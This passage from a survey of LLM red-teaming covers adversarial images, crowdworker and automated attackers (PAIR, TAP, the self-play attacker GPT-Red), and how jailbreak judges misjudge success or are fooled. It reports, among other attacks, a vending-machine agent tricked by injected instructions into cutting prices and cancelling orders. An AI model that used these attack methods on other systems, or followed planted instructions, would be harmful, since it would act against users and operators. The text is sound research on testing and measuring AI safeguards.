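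That is difficult to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2 Chat, which was also trained using human preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, and measured 31.8% for GCG on the same model. How vulnerable a model looks therefore depends heavily on the test, even when the attacker has full access to its weights.

In 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to newer models. They took planted instructions that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B, kept only the cases that had worked there, and tried them on seven other models. The table gives the success rates for five of those models, both for text optimised for one task and for text optimised for many.

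| Target | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The attacks carried over to larger models from the same developer but hardly at all to other companies' models. The two studies are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaks and optimised on one small model, while Zou and colleagues used up to four. Still, a red team that has only GCG and a small open model would probably not learn much about a leading closed model.

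### Images that jailbreak vision-language models

The vision method still works on an LLM that accepts images. In a typical open vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, which the LLM processes alongside those of the user's words. Every stage from the pixels to the answer has a gradient, so an attacker can use PGD to adjust the pixels and make a chosen opening of the answer more likely, using the same kind of loss as GCG.

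In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked open models including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA through images. They started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps to make the models produce toxic phrases in reply to harmless conversations. Every attack succeeded with only small changes to the starting images. When they attacked MiniGPT-4's language model, Vicuna, through text using 30 adversarial tokens, the best method succeeded 8% of the time.

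Carlini and colleagues took the image results as evidence that equally strong text attacks might exist. The results do show that some embeddings make these LLMs misbehave. But an image can produce embeddings that lie between those of real tokens, so there may be no text with the same effect.

Qi and colleagues had a more ambitious goal than eliciting toxic phrases. They tried to make a single image that would jailbreak a model for many kinds of requests. They collected 66 hateful sentences and ran 5,000 steps of PGD to find an image that made MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to produce them. They combined the image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. For comparison, they used AutoPrompt's search to optimise 32 tokens of text for the same goal. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

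| Added to the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimised picture, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimised picture, no bound | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, yet the image also made the model more likely to give such instructions. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and did worse than the unbounded image in every category. For violence and crime, it did worse than no attack. Qi and colleagues cautioned that text attacks may not always be weaker, since better searches might narrow the gap. GCG, one such search, came out soon after the first version of their paper. MiniGPT-4 was also a weak target. When shown an ordinary picture,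 it answered about half of the requests for disinformation or help with violence.

Qi and colleagues also attacked a better-defended model, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, and raised the share of toxic continuations in a standard test from 9.2% to 52.3%. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues also found PGD relatively effective against models that accept images. In their tests, writing the request in the picture rarely worked, although Microsoft's red team had often succeeded that way against another model.

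These attacks all used the target's own weights. Qi and colleagues found that images partly transferred between three models. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, set a harder test, in which the answer had to be both offensive and useful to someone with a harmful purpose. They worked with more than 40 open models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, in fewer than 500 steps, but failed on the others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight in about the same number of steps, but failed on every model outside the group.

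Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one received some additional training data, an image made on the first raised the second's score for answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack, which had almost no effect after three passes through the data.

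Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and they do not rule out transferable images. They got strong transfer to most of their targets by optimising an image on eight near-copies of the target at once. An outsider is unlikely to have such copies of a closed commercial model, but someone attacking a product built on a lightly retrained public model could make them by retraining the public model in several slightly different ways.

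## Finding attacks with people and with other models

If a red team cannot get a gradient attack to work on a closed model, it can have people or another LLM write attacks. Neither method has much precedent in computer vision. A person cannot work out by hand how to shift 150,528 pixel values. Language models accept ordinary text, so anyone who can write can try to attack a chatbot. The resulting prompts also read like ordinary language, so a filter that looks for improbable text will usually miss them.

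### Crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people in the United States to attack Anthropic's models. They asked the workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and let them choose the topics. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching a bad one, and the researchers used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end of each, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

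The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, without knowing which type they were talking to:

- a plain language model, shown one example of a conversation
- the same model, shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which the preference model chose the two least harmful (rejection sampling)
- a model trained to maximise the preference model's score, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

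Each type of model came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights. The 14 examples made little difference, although they had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. Those prompts were probably easier to handle than people who could change their approach. The models that used rejection sampling were the most resistant, perhaps because they tended to avoid answering.

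RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the preference model's scores, and the other types did not. The RLHF models had learned to maximise those scores, which weakens the result. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them finish more tasks in the same time and earn more. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. The researchers found on their own that an RLHF model would write offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, and they say some of their own attacks were missing from the workers' data. A collection of human attacks covers only what the workers happened to think of, whereas someone who runs PGD on every image in a test set knows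 exactly what the test covered.

### Hobbyists and professionals

Many of the people who attacked chatbots after ChatGPT came out were unpaid. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They included security professionals, researchers, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many worried about what the technology might do. Outside the professional teams, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

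The people Inie and colleagues studied learned mainly from each other, through Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups. Most kept no systematic record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should. Companies kept updating the models, so an attack that worked one day could fail the next. The researchers recruited people who were already prominent in online discussions, so the study describes enthusiasts better than it describes ordinary users or criminals.

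They used the interviews to define LLM red teaming as a manual team effort that looks for a model's limits, without malice and with an "alchemist mindset", meaning a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. Requiring the work to be manual would exclude much of what AI companies now call red teaming.

One professional's team started with an algorithmic framework from academic research. It then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing, because it needed tools for a target whose output was "no longer a number, but text". Siva Kumar of Microsoft said his team had similarly moved away from the tools it had used on earlier AI systems.

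### Public contests

At the 2023 DEF CON contest, 2,244 people tested models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 challenges over two and a half days. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' main findings. Some of the most successful tactics, such as asking for a story or a role-play, were hard to tell apart from normal use. Participants who wrote as if they were authorities on a subject could get a model to agree with false claims. The organisers concluded that innocent users may accidentally get the same result by sharing opinions and personal details.

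The success rate was 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. These rates cover 2,702 submissions, far fewer than the number of conversations, so they probably overstate how often an attempt worked. The contest was also a poor way to compare companies. The organisers did not label the data by company, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards.

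Later contests were more specialised. The 2024 event at DEF CON put more emphasis on process and rigour, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* calls a step in the right direction. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people in nine countries test four LLMs for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A red team working only in English would have missed many of the failures the contest was meant to find.

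Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run prize contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. Kahn (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In the first contest, participants could break some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants usually broke them within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

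Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants now attack agents, which takes much more technical skill than persuading a chatbot. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this, although beginners without a technical background can still become competent fairly quickly.

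### Language models that write the questions

Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used an LLM instead. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Gopher also wrote the opening questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability, r, that each answer was offensive. The researchers tried four ways of producing questions:

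1. **Zero-shot generation:** They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and had it continue until they had half a million different questions.
2. **Few-shot generation:** They put five of those questions in the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive answers. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/0.1), so one with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be an example as one with r = 0.1.
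3. **Supervised learning:** They trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive answers.
4. **Reinforcement learning:** They had Gopher write questions, rewarded it more for those with a higher r, and adjusted its weights to make such questions more likely.

Zero-shot generation produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive answers. Few-shot generation drew them more often, with similarly varied questions. Supervised learning did about as well as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied. The most successful version of reinforcement learning drew offensive answers more than 40% of the time.

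Perez and colleagues compared the model-written questions with 2,598 questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project. One model trained by reinforcement learning wrote questions that were as varied as the human ones and succeeded as often. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from zero-shot generation. The researchers concluded that people and models find different failures, so a red team should use both.

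The researchers also searched for other problems by changing Gopher's prompt. They found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely. All these searches depend on the classifier, though, so they miss any harm it doesn't detect.

### Why reinforcement learning settles on one attack

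The version that succeeded more than 40% of the time mostly used one trick. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

This follows from the objective. Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes question x, and R(x) the reward for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward:

E[R(x)] = Σ p(x) · R(x)

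Suppose one question scores 0.45 on average and another scores 0.40. An attacker that asks each half the time averages 0.425, while one that asks only the first averages 0.45. The attacker gets no credit for finding a second question that works, so its best strategy is to keep repeating the first.

Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's probabilities p have moved from their values before this training, p₀. In simplified form, the training maximises

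(1 − α) · E[R(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution no longer puts everything on one question. It multiplies each question's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^((1 − α) · R(x) / α)

The reward in the experiment was −log(1 − r). With α = 0.3, the formula boosts a question with r = 0.99 about 36,000 times as much as one with r = 0.1, compared with only about 850 times as much with α = 0.4. The weaker penalty (α = 0.3) produced the "invisible" questions, and the stronger one (α = 0.4) produced the version that matched the human questions.

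The KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting point but does not compare its attacks with one another. Later methods reward novelty directly. DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues, in effect maximises E[N(x)] while keeping E[r] ≥ d, where N(x) is how much prompt x differs from earlier ones and d is the threshold for unsafe answers.

How well this approach works depends on how it measures the difference between questions. Perez and colleagues measured variety by how many runs of words the questions shared. An attacker rewarded for variety by that measure could score well by rewording the same trick.

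### Attackers that read the answer and try again

Gopher wrote each opening question without seeing how the chatbot had answered the last one. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, let the attacker read the answers and revise its prompts. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), has four steps:

1. An attacker LLM receives a forbidden request and a general tactic (logical argument, appeal to authority or role-play), and writes a prompt.
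2. The target answers the prompt.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it is not, the attacker gets the prompt, answer and score back, considers what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

The attacker sees the whole record of the exchange, while the target sees each prompt as the start of a new conversation. The researchers usually ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel and stopped each after three rounds, so an attack took at most 90 queries.

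Score-based attacks on image classifiers follow a similar loop, but a classifier's scores only show whether a change helped. When an LLM refuses, it often gives a reason, and the attacking LLM can use that reason to choose a different approach.

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests, with about 10 queries for each success, and GPT-4 on 48%, with about 24. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna and used about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR did badly on models with stronger safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests with Llama 2 Chat and none with Claude 2.

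*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes four variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator LLM discards any that are no longer requests for the forbidden information. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The search ends when an answer scores 10, or after ten rounds.

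*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as a beam search, meaning one that keeps a fixed number of candidates, W, at each step:

Sₜ₊₁ = the W prompts with the highest scores among the valid variations of Sₜ

The attacker keeps only ten prompts each round and writes four variations of each, so it never writes more than 40 in a round. If it kept every prompt, it would have more than a million by the tenth round.

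Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the share of requests on which each method succeeded and the average number of queries to the target.

| Target | PAIR | PAIR queries | TAP | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
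| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

The attacker in both methods was Vicuna, a much weaker model than GPT-4, so an attacker does not need to be as capable as its target. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell to 48% without branching and to 72% without the check for off-topic prompts. Removing the check also more than doubled the number of queries. Off-topic prompts use up queries and can push useful prompts out of the top ten.

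Reported success rates for GCG, a white-box attack, differ widely on Llama 2 Chat. Mehrotra and colleagues list 54%, which suggests that white-box attacks still had an advantage on some models, but Chao and colleagues give only 2% in the latest version of their paper.

### How instructions change what testers find

Crowdworkers and attacking LLMs need to be told what to look for. Two vision researchers who run PGD with the same settings run the same test, but "make the AI behave badly" can be interpreted in many ways. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated). The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some never defined harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

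The researchers then tested whether such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and had an LLM rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the general version named only physical harm, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular poison. A small LLM wrote 100 attacks from each version, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The table gives the attack success rates for the 20,812 that produced usable results.

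| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described generally | 18.3% |
| Harm described in intermediate detail | 16.1% |
| Harm described specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Specific instructions were the most effective kind for psychological harm and the least effective for the other two types of harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and 5.3% with specific ones, probably because naming a poison triggered refusals.

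The researchers assigned the kind of harm and level of detail themselves, so the evidence for those effects is fairly good. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because each of the five original documents either had them or did not, and the documents also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues also argue that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the target model. In their statistical model, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, the change of harm would raise the rate to about 20% and the change of target to about 21%. The comparison covers only five open models, three of them from one company, so the target might matter more in a more varied group. The main patterns still held when the researchers used a leading closed model as the attacker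 and when they used it as the target.

No people took part in the simulations. LLMs are sensitive to small changes in wording, and human testers may react differently to the same instructions. For automated testing, though, a low success rate may reflect the instructions as well as the model's resistance, so a red team should publish the instructions with the success rate.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an LLM trained to attack the company's other models, mainly through prompt injection. Like PAIR, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. PAIR's attacker was an ordinary LLM with special instructions, whereas GPT-Red learned to attack through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as in some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves.

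The training used self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defending LLMs learned at the same time:

1. A scenario gives a defender a task and specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or a tool's output.
2. GPT-Red plants its instructions there.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender fails in the way the scenario specifies.
4. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task.

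Requiring the defender to finish its task keeps it from winning by refusing everything. Self-play also reduces the risk that the attacker keeps repeating one kind of attack. Gopher's target never changed, so questions about being invisible kept working. GPT-Red's defenders learned to resist its attacks, so GPT-Red had to find new ones to keep earning rewards.

An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. These plant text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so the model may treat the attacker's conclusion as its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team had never seen this class of attack. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help.

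GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used, and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test, it stole data from a programming agent in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when simply instructed to attack.

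OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because it does not want attackers to have the abilities it trained into the model. The concern is reasonable, since GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. But without access to GPT-Red, outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests or use it on other companies' products.

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the model's normal abilities did not decline and it did not start refusing legitimate requests. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so the 0.05% does not show how well the model would resist an attacker with different methods.

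### Whether automated attackers have overtaken people

Models have probably overtaken people at finding prompt injection attacks, at least against some models. OpenAI rebuilt the prompt-injection scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios, so it was not just repeating attacks it had learned for them.

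The size of the gap is less certain, partly because OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made or how much time the people spent. GPT-Red had also trained extensively against OpenAI's own models, which few outsiders could do. People can do much better against other targets, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants in the original competition broke in every scenario. As recently as 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people were more effective than automated attacks against published defences.

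Prompt injection suits an automated attacker because a program can check whether an agent sent a file or changed a price, and reward the attacker if it did. OpenAI's results do not show that GPT-Red would be as good at finding subtle bias, bad medical advice or a harmful reply to someone in distress, where success is harder to define. For these harms, an automated attacker is limited by the accuracy of the judge that rewards it. People can also notice kinds of harm that nobody told them to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that automation helps a red team cover more risks but that people remain crucial.

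GPT-Red found a type of attack that was new to its developers, so we can no longer assume that only people will discover new types. But OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red teams, and three months after it described GPT-Red, four other AI companies were sponsoring Gray Swan's contest for human attackers.

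## Scoring an attack: from wrong labels to judged harm

A program can score an attack on an image classifier by comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label, but for an LLM a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. It depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as on the model.

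### How HarmBench measures success

For a forbidden behaviour b and N attack prompts, Mazeika and colleagues define the rate as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(g_T(xᵢ), b)

Here g_T(xᵢ) is the first T tokens of the model's answer to prompt xᵢ, and c is the judge's verdict (1 or 0). If 3 of 20 prompts succeed, the ASR is 15%. A classifier's robust accuracy can only overstate its resistance, but an ASR can be too low if the attack is weak, or too high if the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

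Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and they designed HarmBench as a single replacement. Every attack is tested on the same 510 behaviours, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time. They tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every attack did badly on at least one model, but none of the models resisted all the attacks. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found that models trained on human feedback were more resistant the larger they were.

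Changing the answer length T moved the ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases, probably because a longer answer has more room for such a phrase. Earlier papers used different lengths, so their results were not comparable. HarmBench fixes T at 512 tokens.

### How well judges agree with people

The first automatic judges searched an answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted the attack as successful if they found none. Later researchers gave a general-purpose LLM written instructions for judging answers, or trained a classifier to judge them. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 answers.

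| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe text | 66.9% |
| GPT-4, with the instructions from PAIR | 88.4% |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 93.2% |

GPT-4 labelled the training data for HarmBench's classifier, using instructions based on the human labellers' rules. Those better instructions probably explain some of the classifier's advantage over GPT-4 in the table.

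The researchers also tested the judges on unusual answers. When they replaced the model's answer with a random harmless paragraph, the phrase search was right only 28.2% of the time, because such paragraphs contain no refusal. GPT-4 was right every time and HarmBench's classifier 98% of the time. When an answer began with a refusal but then complied, the phrase search was right 45.2% of the time and the classifier 95.7%.

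Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, later got a less favourable result. A compressed version of the classifier was 90.1% accurate on 596 answers from the same collection. It missed only 2.6% of the harmful answers but flagged about 16% of the harmless ones as harmful. Three small general-purpose LLMs made the opposite mistake, missing between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might have helped, but a researcher who used one of these LLMs without checking it would have greatly underestimated the ASR.

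### Answers that neither refuse nor help

One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack and found that GPT-4 did not refuse, but its full answers were mostly too vague or incoherent to be useful to an attacker.

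Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions with answers that a person could check. An LLM judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

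Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of automatic judges. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a positive error in the table means that the judge overrated attacks on average. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

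| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| LLM with PAIR's instructions | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search tended to rank the better attacks below the worse ones. Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks that stop a model from refusing also make it less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any fall in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

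HarmBench and StrongREJECT define a successful attack differently. If a model writes a malicious program that doesn't run, HarmBench counts the attack as a success because the model attempted the task. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its ability. StrongREJECT measures what the attacker gains, so a weak model can score as safe because it is bad at the task. HarmBench's rule is better for testing whether refusals will still work once models improve, while StrongREJECT's is better for estimating how much harm a model could do now.

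The choice of judge can still decide which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translation into rare languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when scored by a phrase search, but the lowest, 2.7%, when scored by an LLM following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

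The phrase search counted the most attacks as successful overall, but the trained classifier and the LLM judge had no clear ranking. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the LLM. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to show which was right.

### Small errors and low success rates

A judge that is right 93% of the time can badly distort a low attack success rate (ASR). Suppose it is 93% accurate on both successes and failures, and 200 out of 10,000 attacks really succeed, a true ASR of 2%. The judge correctly counts 186 of the successes, but it also counts 7% of the 9,800 failures, or 686, as successes. The reported ASR is 872 out of 10,000, or 8.7%, more than four times the true rate.

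Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

reported ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If a developer then halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 8.7% to 7.9% because of the judge's mistakes.

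Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "success" verdicts that are correct. This works only if the tester measures precision on answers with about the same share of harmful ones as the attacks produced. In a collection where half the answers are harmful, the judge in the example has a precision of 93%, and the correction lowers the ASR from 8.7% to 8.1%. Among the 10,000 attacks, its precision is 186 out of 872, or 21%, and the same correction gives 1.9%. The precision published with a judge usually comes from a collection with a much larger share of harmful answers than a well-defended model would produce.

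The judge may also make more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that attackers break equally often, 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge mostly makes false alarms on the first model and mostly misses successful attacks on the second, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. In practice, another team found that its judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models.

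### Repeated attempts

An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so an attacker who fails can simply ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers who tried each request only once would report the same model as 99% safe. The formula is only a rough guide, because real requests differ in difficulty and some may never succeed.

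Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. It answered none of them when asked once, according to all three judges. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, at a common default setting for randomness, and counted a request as successful if the judge accepted its best answer. The ASR was 100% according to the phrase search, 80% according to the trained classifier and 50% according to the LLM with StrongREJECT's instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated 42%. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing, though much of the apparent rise came from incoherent answers that the weaker judges wrongly accepted.

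Vision researchers also make repeated attempts, restarting PGD from many random points and counting an image as broken if any run succeeds. Extra runs can't create false successes, because a program checks each label exactly. An imperfect judge, however, could make a mistake on each extra answer. Suppose it wrongly flags 7% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent. With 100 attempts per prompt, it will flag at least one harmless answer 99.9% of the time, giving a model that never said anything harmful an ASR of nearly 100%.

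*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and finds that false alarms inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, a published attack. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and submits it up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

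The paper's title comes from its finding that the judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. That figure understates their accuracy in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result is still a serious problem for attack success rates, because flagged answers count as successes. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some behaviours almost all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

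### Attacks on the judge

An LLM judge reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it can be a target too. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers attacks on judges both during their training and in use. Judges can also fail without an attacker. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had an LLM rewrite harmful answers in other styles while keeping their content. One widely used judge missed 12% of the harmful answers before the rewrite and 36% when they were told as stories. When the researchers deliberately added harmless text around the harmful content, one of the four judges passed every harmful answer as safe.

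Gao found a similar weakness in general-purpose LLMs used as judges. Harmless additions changed between 57% and 100% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with only 3.4% for HarmBench's classifier. But with access to the classifier's weights, Gao used GCG, the gradient search for jailbreak suffixes, to change its verdict on 21 of 30 answers.

Researchers are also using the bounded image attack again, this time against judges. Developers use vision-language models to rate the quality of generated images and to check whether they break safety rules. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed images within a small ε so that these judges gave them higher scores. Their method makes a judge more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about the image, and the same change can also work on judges with different scoring systems.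 An attacker could use it to get an unsafe image past a filter or to move an image generator up a public leaderboard.

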